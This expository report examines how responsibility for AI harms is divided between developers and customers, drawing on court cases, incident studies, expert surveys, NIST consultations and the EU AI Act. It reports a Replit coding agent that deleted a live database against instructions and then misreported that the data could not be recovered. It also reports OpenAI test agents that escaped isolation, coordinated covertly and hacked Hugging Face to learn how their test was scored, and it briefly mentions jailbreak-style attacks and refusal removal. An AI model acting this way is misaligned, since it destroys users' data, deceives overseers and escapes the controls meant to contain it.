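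The customer sees more, though perhaps less than expected. Infermedica, a health technology company, runs a free public symptom checker called Symptomate. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* draws on its logs of 116,890 completed sessions from 2025. The logs contain each person's age, sex and symptoms, the number of questions, the recommended level of care and what the person then intended to do. Symptomate is not attached to any health system, so its logs alone cannot show whether the person saw a doctor or whether the advice was right. A hospital that ran the same tool could compare the advice with its own patient records.

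| Information | Developer that hosts the model | Developer after releasing weights | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and safety tests | Yes | Yes | Only what the developer shares |
| Prompts and answers | Yes, within contracts and privacy rules | No | Yes |
| Purpose of the service and its users | Partly, from system prompts | No | Yes |
| Whether anyone reviews or follows the output | Rarely | No | Yes, if it checks |
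| Later effects on end users | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
| Effects on people who never use the service | Rarely | No | Only if it looks for them or they complain |
| The same fault in several customers' services | Often | No | No |

People who never use the system are the hardest to observe. The résumé screener's records contain a rejected applicant's career history and score, but not how well she would have done the job. She knows her own abilities but sees only the rejection. The employer could learn how often the screener is wrong by paying to interview a random sample of the people it rejects.

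Each party partly chooses how much it sees, which complicates the argument that duty should follow knowledge. Some customers pay for contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their prompts. A law firm may need this to protect its clients, but it prevents the developer from looking back for a pattern of dangerous answers. An employer can also decide not to record how often its recruiters overrule the screener.

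The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how others deploy it. The developer can count downloads, but one download may serve a million people and another may never be used. If someone removes the safeguards and runs the altered copy privately, there may be no company with a record of it. Usage studies therefore provide the least information about the copies whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

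## Incidents and court cases: who decided what

Unlike usage records, incident investigations and lawsuits start from the harm and work back to the decisions that led to it. Five well-documented cases differ in who made those decisions. The questions for each case are what the developer and the customer decided, what the setting contributed, which single change would probably have prevented the harm, and whom a court or an accuser held responsible. Choosing that change takes judgement, because several changes might each have been enough.

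### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada relied on that page when it refused to pay.

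In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

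Air Canada decided to let its chatbot answer questions about refunds. An error in this setting was more likely to do harm because a bereaved traveller has to book quickly and the answer appeared on the airline's own site. The airline could probably have prevented the loss by having the chatbot display the policy text instead of restating it.

The developer's role is unknown because the tribunal named no supplier and Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked. It may not have been a general-purpose model, since the exchange took place a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. Nobody asked the tribunal to divide the blame between the airline and a supplier, and its ruling does not bind other courts.

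### Workday's screening tools

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person read the application.

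Workday designed the tools, so it is the developer here, although the case concerns specialised hiring software rather than general-purpose AI. The employers chose to use the tools and set the requirements for each job. Workday argues in its defence that its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed part of *Mobley v. Workday* to continue. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", meaning someone who acts on their behalf. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated,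 because at those stages a judge decides only whether a case may go forward and in what form.

The setting increases the scale of the potential harm, because an applicant may meet the same tool at dozens of employers. Workday told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. If Mobley's allegations are true, the most useful change would have been to compare rejection rates by age, race and disability, and then correct the tool. An employer could do this for its own applicants, but only Workday could do it across all employers. Holding Workday liable would not release the employers, because an agent is generally liable in addition to the party it acts for.

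### Character.AI

Character Technologies made both the developer's and the customer's decisions, because it trained its own models and ran Character.AI, the app in which people talked to invented characters. It decided how to train the models, what minimum age to set, how to limit romantic conversation and how the app should respond to any mention of self-harm. End users created many of the characters.

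In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app's characters over months of private conversation, mostly out of his parents' sight, and that the company had released a dangerously designed product to children. She also accused Google, where the founders had previously worked, of contributing to the technology.

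In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design and claims against Google. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and no court decided whether the app had caused the death.

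Keeping children out of open-ended conversations, as the company did in November 2025, is the change most likely to have helped. But it is much less certain that this would have saved the boy than that a policy page would have prevented Moffatt's financial loss, because a suicide rarely has one cause. Although one firm held both roles, the argument over who should answer continued, shifting to Google as a possible supplier.

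### Replit's coding agent

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was using it to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The agent still ran commands that deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin recovered it with Replit's own rollback feature.

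Three parties made decisions here. Anthropic had developed the Claude models on which Replit mainly built its agent. Replit, the customer, let the agent work directly on the live database. Lemkin, the end user, relied on a written instruction to hold the agent back. Replit marketed the product to people who cannot program, and they are unlikely to know to keep a separate copy for testing.

A separate copy of the database would probably have prevented the loss, and Replit began creating one automatically soon afterwards. A model that reliably obeyed the instruction would also have prevented it, but Replit could not count on that, though it could control access to the database. The deletion would probably count as a control incident under the definition that US agencies published in October 2026.

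The agent later said that it had "panicked". That explanation is more text from the same model, so it is poor evidence of the cause. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehaviour by AI agents, is similarly cautious even about the reasoning that models write while they work, and treats it as a description of what the model did rather than a report of its motive.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit accepted blame publicly without any legal finding, and it drew far more criticism than Anthropic.

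### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, began with a test inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI, it was routinely measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack computer systems. It had switched off certain safeguards for the test. In July 2026 the models, acting as agents, got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face. They also reached a customer of the computing company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

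The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks, a mistake the makers of the test had not noticed. The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

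OpenAI made nearly all the decisions that mattered, including the choice of model, which safeguards to switch off, how many agents to run and how to monitor them. No customer had bought, configured or deployed anything. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, estimates in his summary of the investigation that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. The setting also involved impossible tasks, a very large number of agents running at once, and machines that were less separate than OpenAI believed.

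Effective isolation would have been the surest protection because it would not have depended on anyone's judgement. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board, and that OpenAI's on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. If they had stopped it and closed that channel, the July attack might not have happened.

OpenAI was slow to recognise its own part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were to blame and announced this the next day. It has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The law professor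 Keith Porcaro uses the case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) to argue for strict liability, which would apply regardless of fault.

METR's investigation is better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's fault. According to Greenblatt, the agreed scope excluded the quality of the safeguards, the extent of the damage and OpenAI's response. OpenAI also set the dates to examine and could remove confidential information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise. The three people investigating had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and METR describes these agents as often unreliable.

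### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the rights or safety of the community. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

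No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

Much may depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. The company had called the incident unprecedented. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's view that it was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. Both descriptions can be true, since the first event of its kind can still follow from a known weakness. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (AFP, 2026) quotes the complaint's central charge, that OpenAI carried out development and testing "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". The June alert is likely to matter because it came before the attack.

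Florida has also sued OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* that the company released ChatGPT despite repeated warnings and falsely assured users that it was safe. Unlike California's account of the break-in, Florida's theory depends on a deployed product and people who used it.

That difference limits any theory that bases responsibility on a customer's deployment. Hugging Face was harmed before there was a customer, so nobody would be responsible under such a theory, whereas OpenAI would be responsible under a theory based on control over the context.

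*Deviant Machines* lists several incidents like the break-in that occurred during developers' training and testing, including four that affected outsiders during an evaluation Anthropic ran with a partner. For many of these incidents, the study reports high confidence that an AI agent took the action but only low or medium confidence in the explanation of why. Most of the explanations come from the developers.

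### The five cases compared

| Case | Change that would probably have prevented the harm | Who could have made it | Who had to answer | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Show the policy text | Customer | Air Canada | Tribunal ruling, 2024 |
| Workday | Compare rejection rates and correct the tool | Workday for all applicants, each employer for its own | Workday, by allegation | Allowed to proceed in 2024 and 2025, with no finding of discrimination |
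| Character.AI | Keep children out of open-ended chats | One firm in both roles | The firm, its founders and Google, by allegation | Settlement agreed in 2026, with no finding |
| Replit | Keep the agent off the live database | Customer | Replit, which accepted blame | No ruling |
| Hugging Face | Isolate the agents effectively | Developer | OpenAI, by California's allegation | Suit filed in November 2026 |

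Only the Air Canada case produced a final ruling on who was responsible. The accused party was usually the one the injured person had dealt with or could easily identify. Mobley is the main exception, since he sued the employers' supplier instead of the employers.

The Replit case is the only one of the five in which a developer clearly supplied a general-purpose model to a separate customer, and it never became a test of the developer's liability. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how a court would divide responsibility between developer and customer. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for model developers.

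### Studies of many incidents

Researchers have tried to generalize beyond individual cases by classifying hundreds or thousands of them. Most of this work uses public databases built from news reports, such as the AI Incident Database.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, sorted 962 of that database's incidents by who had developed the system and who had deployed it. Developer and deployer were both known in 71.5 per cent of incidents. They were the same party in almost 45 per cent of all incidents and separate parties, who could dispute the blame, in roughly a quarter. Neither was known in 9.4 per cent, and four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, voices or videos.

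Knowing who was responsible did not make an official response more likely. Of the 163 reports tagged in the database as official responses from a developer or deployer, Richards and colleagues judged that only five were. They found no response from a large technology company to an incident in which another business had deployed its language model. In one case, a sepsis prediction system made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, and the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers had been able to adjust it.

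Studies of the causes of incidents reach very different results. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues read reports of 499 incidents for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) and recorded what had gone wrong in each, allowing more than one cause per incident.

| Source of the failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Use, including deliberate misuse | 301 |
| Development and testing | 118 |
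| Design, including the collection of training data | 112 |
| Release, including poor documentation | 9 |

About 60 per cent of the incidents involved a failure in use, and in 198 of them someone used the system maliciously. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system.

By contrast, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, attributed 74 per cent of the mismatches behind workplace incidents to developers. They asked 202 workers and 197 developers whether an AI system for a particular task should be, for example, practical or imaginative. If an overly imaginative system had caused an incident in a task for which workers wanted a practical one, and the surveyed developers preferred an imaginative one, the study attributed the mismatch to developers. Those developers had not necessarily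 built the system in question, so the figure shows how often developers' preferences match the traits that caused trouble, not whether a particular developer was at fault.

The two studies disagree partly because they cover different incidents and partly because their researchers looked for different kinds of cause. Li and colleagues looked for the failure closest to the harm, which tends to place responsibility on whoever acted last, while De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues looked for a design preference, which tends to identify an earlier cause. Some incidents need both explanations, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model may invent court cases that a lawyer then cites in a brief without checking them.

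The largest recent study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to identify the provider and deployer in 9,001 incidents from three databases. Its answers matched a second model's more closely for providers than for deployers, which suggests that the deployer's role is less clear in news reports. Sources also define "deployer" differently. After hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them other people's Instagram accounts, the AI Incident Database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers, while the study listed only Meta.

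They then compared 1,901 of the incidents with the risks that the companies had disclosed to investors, as US securities law requires. Companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58 per cent of incidents when they provided the system, but in 24 per cent when they only deployed it. Companies that deploy AI may therefore give less attention to its particular risks, or cover them with general warnings about defective products.

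The developer of a general-purpose model inside another company's product did not count as a provider in this study. Including these developers added only 53 incidents. That could mean the underlying model is seldom important, but reporters may also not know or mention which model a product uses.

### What the databases and courts miss

These percentages describe reported incidents, and the reporting is uneven. Suppose that developers' decisions cause 1,000 harms and customers' decisions cause another 1,000. If journalists hear of one in ten of the first group and one in fifty of the second, a database will contain 100 harms from developers' decisions and 20 from customers'. A researcher who codes every entry correctly will attribute 83 per cent of the harm to developers, although the true share is half.

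The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues expect journalists to overreport sensational events such as deepfake impersonations, which count as failures in use. Developers often don't disclose faults in training data or safety testing, and usually have no duty to. Customers' failures can be hidden too, for instance when employees conceal their use of AI. Harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of skill, rarely produce a single event that a database could record.

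Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the matched incidents. Incident databases also over-represent large companies and English-language news. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases contain only information that someone has made public or volunteered.

The databases also don't record how often systems run without trouble. A list of ten incidents looks the same whether they occurred in a thousand uses or a billion, so incident counts cannot show whether developers' tests or customers' services are more dangerous per use.

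Counts based on users are particularly problematic when children are harmed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that the harmed child is often neither the account holder nor the user. For example, someone else may have put the child's face into a fake image. In such cases, rules centred on the end user can assign responsibility to the wrong party and give developers too little reason to act.

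Even fewer harms lead to lawsuits, because the injured person has to know that AI was involved, identify a defendant, find a lawyer and have a loss large enough to justify the cost. Moffatt could sue over a few hundred dollars partly because British Columbia has a cheap tribunal for small claims. Plaintiffs also have reason to name the company with the most money, even if someone else contributed more to the harm.

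Many of the remaining cases then settle. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties tend to settle when both can predict the result, so an unusually large share of the cases that courts decide are uncertain ones. A company facing a grieving family may also settle to avoid publicity, even if it expects to win, and the public then never learns how a court would have judged its decisions.

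## Surveys and consultations: whom people hold responsible

Researchers and government agencies have asked many people how they would divide responsibility between a developer and its customer, a question courts have rarely had to decide. The answers depend partly on the respondents' own place in the supply chain.

### A panel of 272 specialists

The most direct evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), a study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They can then correct misunderstandings, so the remaining disagreements are more likely to be real.

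The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries through a database of specialists, recommendations from participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

The study covered 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, cyberattacks, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of party from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The table gives the usual range of the median, which is the middle score when the scores are put in order.

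| Party | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4 to 5 for nearly all risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4 to 5 for most risks |
| Customers | Moderate to high for many risks |
| End users | At most moderate |
| Affected people | 2 to 3 for most risks |

The experts also rated how vulnerable each party was. End users and affected people were the most vulnerable, scoring 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, but had the least responsibility for prevention. One expert argued that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, and that making them responsible would misplace accountability. Airline passengers are in a similar position, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability rules protect them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, describes such mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent". It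 adds that a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit.

### Where developers and customers come closest

On this scale, 3 is moderate and 4 is high, so developers and customers could both score 4 for some risks. The experts' written reasons suggest for which risks the two groups' scores are closest.

The gap is probably widest for weapons, cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and AI systems with goals of their own. Respondents were particularly likely to agree that developers bear high responsibility for malicious use and for the safety of the AI system itself. The researchers argue that for these risks the model directly enables the harm, and that customers would act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst harm.

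The gap seems smaller for discrimination and privacy. One expert compared a general-purpose model to a knife, arguing that manufacturers would sell only blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. This expert therefore wanted users to bear more responsibility for discrimination than developers. Another observed that many companies switch on their cloud platform's bias detection and trust it to work. That expert considered the platform highly responsible, but thought users should still check the outputs. On privacy, the expert who wanted responsibility to follow control over exposure ranked the customer as most responsible.

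These comments are more useful for understanding why the experts disagreed than for judging how common each view was. The researchers chose them partly because they reflected views that several experts held, but also because each added a different argument.

The study's categories also make the comparison harder. A "deployer" puts AI into its products or internal work, while a "user" relies on an AI system without changing it much. An employer that buys a résumé screener could be both. A health company that builds a symptom checker on a general-purpose model might instead count as a specialised developer. One expert called a bank that uses AI for lending decisions a user, and asked for a separate category for people refused loans. A customer's responsibility may therefore be spread over three of the seven scores, so the deployer's score alone could understate it.

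### One score for three questions

The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of how far a party should lead efforts to address the risk (obligation), whether it has the skills and resources to do so (capability), and how much it contributes to the harm (causal influence). However, they asked for only one score and acknowledge this as a limitation.

Suppose an expert considers a résumé screener that rejects applicants unfairly. In this invented example, the expert might give the developer separate scores of 4 for obligation, 5 for capability and 3 for causal influence, and give the employer 4, 3 and 5. Both average 4, although the employer did more to cause the harm and the developer could do more to prevent it.

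The scores also can't be converted into percentages of blame, because they don't add up to a fixed total. Developers and governments can both score 5 for the same risk.

None of the three components covers compensation, which is often owed by someone who neither caused the harm nor could easily have prevented it. A delivery company, for example, may have to pay when one of its drivers carelessly hits a cyclist, even if it trained the driver well. An expert could give the developer a 5 for its ability to prevent biased rankings and still think the employer should compensate a rejected applicant.

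The researchers think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. Better data could show who is exposed to a risk, but not how much weight to give the party closest to the harm compared with one further removed from it. The ratings are good evidence of what these specialists think the parties should do, but much weaker evidence of what causes harm in practice. Studies of actual incidents have reached conflicting results on those causes.

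### Who the panel represents

About 69 per cent of the participants who named their type of employer worked at universities or other research organisations. Only nine people, or 4 per cent, worked for companies developing the most advanced AI. Of the whole sample, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. They did not specifically recruit patients or job applicants, so the views of the people they identify as most vulnerable are largely missing.

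Some of those involved also have a commercial interest in the subject. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Banks are usually customers of AI developers, so it suits them if developers are found to bear the most responsibility. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* quotes one participant, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who found the imbalance between responsibility and vulnerability especially striking. He co-founded Trustible, which sells AI governance software and may gain customers if more companies worry about their responsibilities for AI. One person out of 272 can hardly have changed the results, but many others on the panel also work on AI governance.

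### How engineers and customers see their own part

People who build AI have given quite different answers. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many of them did not think they had the power, ability or responsibility to address the questions in responsible AI guidelines about how their systems might cause harm. They often saw these questions as work for the next or previous person in the supply chain.

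Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. It lets an engineer work on one part without understanding the rest. An engineer who trains a model to rank documents may therefore regard hiring discrimination as a problem for whoever turns the model into a résumé screener.

These interviews are compatible with the Delphi study because the specialists said who ought to act, while the engineers described what they saw as their own job. Together, the two studies suggest that a duty can fall to people who don't believe they have it. However, twenty-seven interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, and they took place before companies widely used AI agents.

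Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* includes a somewhat newer survey of more than 1,000 organisations that use AI. In it, 88 per cent agreed that those who develop foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, are responsible for mitigating all the associated risks. That answer suits companies that buy their models from someone else. The word "all" also makes the statement a poor test of what customers think about shared duties, since a company could agree with it and still test its own service carefully. The survey dates from early 2024, so it is too old to show what customers now think about agents.

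A panel at a conference in Boston in September 2025 discussed a more flexible rule, according to ACT | The App Association's *Distributing Risk in the AI Value Chain* (2025). The panellists explored how accountability could shift among developers, customers and end users depending on what each knows and can do about a risk. This resembles the Berkeley profile's rule. The association represents smaller app companies, which often build on models they did not train. A rule based on knowledge and ability would tend to place less responsibility on them than on the largest developers.

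### What respondents asked of NIST

NIST has consulted the public repeatedly, and the responses show what organised groups want. In 2021 it received 106 responses about its planned AI framework. Microsoft asked for consistency with existing frameworks, and the Berkeley researchers warned about unintended uses. These responses came more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how people would now divide responsibility for general-purpose models.

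A newer consultation, on securing AI agents, drew more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary from the Technology Policy Institute, reports that commenters most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. It lists Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, two trade associations and a university research centre among those who asked for this.

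Respondents nevertheless described agents as fundamentally different from ordinary software and chatbots. Agents reason unpredictably, use delegated authority, remember earlier work and take many steps at machine speed. The consulting firm BCG argued that security now depends on what a system is allowed to execute as well as what a model can generate. These respondents could accept that AI is different without wanting a separate regime, because the existing way of organising the work can still suit a new risk.

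Many of the proposals would assign work to whoever builds or runs the finished system. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and two other organisations argued for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. For the coding agent, an ordinary program could block any command to delete the live database, whatever the model wrote. Other respondents cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90 per cent of the time. Docusign, whose customers sign contracts online, warned that an agent could renew a $1 million contract without a human check.

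This emphasis differs from the Delphi panel's, which gave developers the highest scores. One reason is that NIST asked only how to secure agents, whereas the panel considered risks ranging from discrimination to weapons. Commercial interest may be another, since the Frontier Model Forum represents leading developers, who would benefit if others did more of the work. But David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who has no such interest, gives the same advice, so support for it is not limited to the industry.

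Companies also had an interest in which safeguards NIST recommended. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, wanted each agent to have its own digital identity. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST adopts one company's design, competitors may have to build around it. They expect even a voluntary standard to influence negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. The App Association was the only respondent to raise the effect on competition directly, warning that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers.

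### Uncertainty about who responds to an incident

Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST in March that existing federal guidance on incidents did not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. NIST held a workshop on incident management on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. It had invited developers, service providers, incident responders, operators of critical infrastructure, academics, security specialists and officials. The invitation did not mention consumer groups or people harmed by AI, but NIST's slides list presentations from both civil society and industry. The slides also list a panel on roles and responsibilities for agents.

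In IR 8621, its report on the workshop, NIST proposes clarifying who should do what and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare. It also proposes work on monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents.

Opinion is stronger evidence about confusion over roles than about the causes of harm, because responders' uncertainty about who should investigate an incident, notify others or stop the system can itself delay the response. The workshop shows that NIST took the problem seriously enough to plan further work, but not how often such confusion has made an incident worse.

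The same problem arises with internet-connected devices. A NIST report on their security found that the balance of responsibility between manufacturers and users varied by sector, and that both needed the right incentives. A hospital with its own engineers can reasonably do more to secure a connected heart monitor than a patient who takes one home.

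## Statutes: how the law divides duties

NIST can ask everyone involved to share the work, but a regulator must know whose duty it was before it can fine anyone, so statutes name the responsible party in advance. The European Union bases some duties on the use of an AI system and others on the model inside it. American states have mostly picked one of these approaches, and the United Kingdom has not yet passed either kind of law.

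### Two tracks in the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. One set of duties depends on what a system is for. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including hiring, education, credit and policing. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under the laws listed in Annex I. The résumé screener is high-risk because Annex III includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The symptom checker would probably be high-risk as a medical device. The coding agent falls under neither annex, even though it could do a lot of damage on a live server.

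Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine its data for bias, write instructions, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Before release, the provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and afterwards it must report serious incidents.

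The deployer, the customer that uses the system, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. An employer must also tell applicants that it is using such a system on them.

The other set of duties applies to developers of general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with the models. These developers must document how they trained and tested each model, tell customers about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties.

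The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also run adversarial tests on it, assess and reduce Europe-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Act thus treats risk as belonging to both the model and its use. It links the two sets of duties by requiring the developer to give the customer information, much as McDermid and colleagues recommend. But supplying documents does not make the model fit for a sensitive use. The developer of the screener's model must describe any methods it used to find biases in its training data, but need not test how the model ranks applicants.

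### When a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a customer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also takes on those duties if it makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing the system's purpose, and the article expressly includes general-purpose systems in this rule.

Suppose a recruiter pastes 300 résumés into a chatbot sold for general office work and asks for the best twenty. On a plain reading of Article 25, the employer has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and is now the provider of a high-risk system. It must then write technical documentation for software it cannot inspect, and it may not realize it has this duty. An employer that builds a résumé screener on a model it reaches through a programming interface is a provider regardless of Article 25, because it has developed a system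 and put it into service under its own name.

When Article 25 applies, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate closely and supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access. It does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave an employer with all the provider's duties and less help in meeting them. The employer would still be entitled to the information that developers of general-purpose models owe to companies that build on them.

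Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a customer who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the customer cannot find out or estimate the original's training computation, the cutoff is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

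An employer that fine-tunes a model will almost never reach this limit. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations for each weight and each token of text. If a developer trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If the employer's old hiring decisions come to 100 million tokens, fine-tuning the model on them once would take about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or 1/150,000 of the original training.

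**Original training: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

**Fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations**

A third of the original figure is 2.1 × 10²⁴, or 50,000 times what the employer used.

Computation is easy to estimate, and the test spares thousands of small firms from documenting a model they barely changed. But computation is a poor measure of danger. Qi and colleagues removed most of two models' refusals with a handful of harmful examples, which takes very little computation. The employer remains responsible anyway because hiring is a high-risk use. However, a customer that removes the refusals from an open-weight model and offers it for a purpose outside the high-risk lists may have few duties under either part of the Act.

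### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from August 2026. Technical standards were late, so companies had no settled way to show that they complied, and many member states had not set up their authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties and made some smaller changes. These are the dates that now apply:

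| Duties | Apply from | Previous date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| New ban on AI for sexual abuse images | 2 December 2026 | None |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

For the next year, therefore, the Commission can enforce duties against the developer of the screener's model, while the employer's high-risk duties will not yet apply. This order results from the missing standards, not from a belief among legislators that developers are more responsible.

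Some systems will have even more time. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a type of system that is lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. A vendor that sells its first résumé screener in November 2027 could keep selling the same design after the deadline. It is less clear whether replacing the underlying model, which vendors do often, counts as a significant change.

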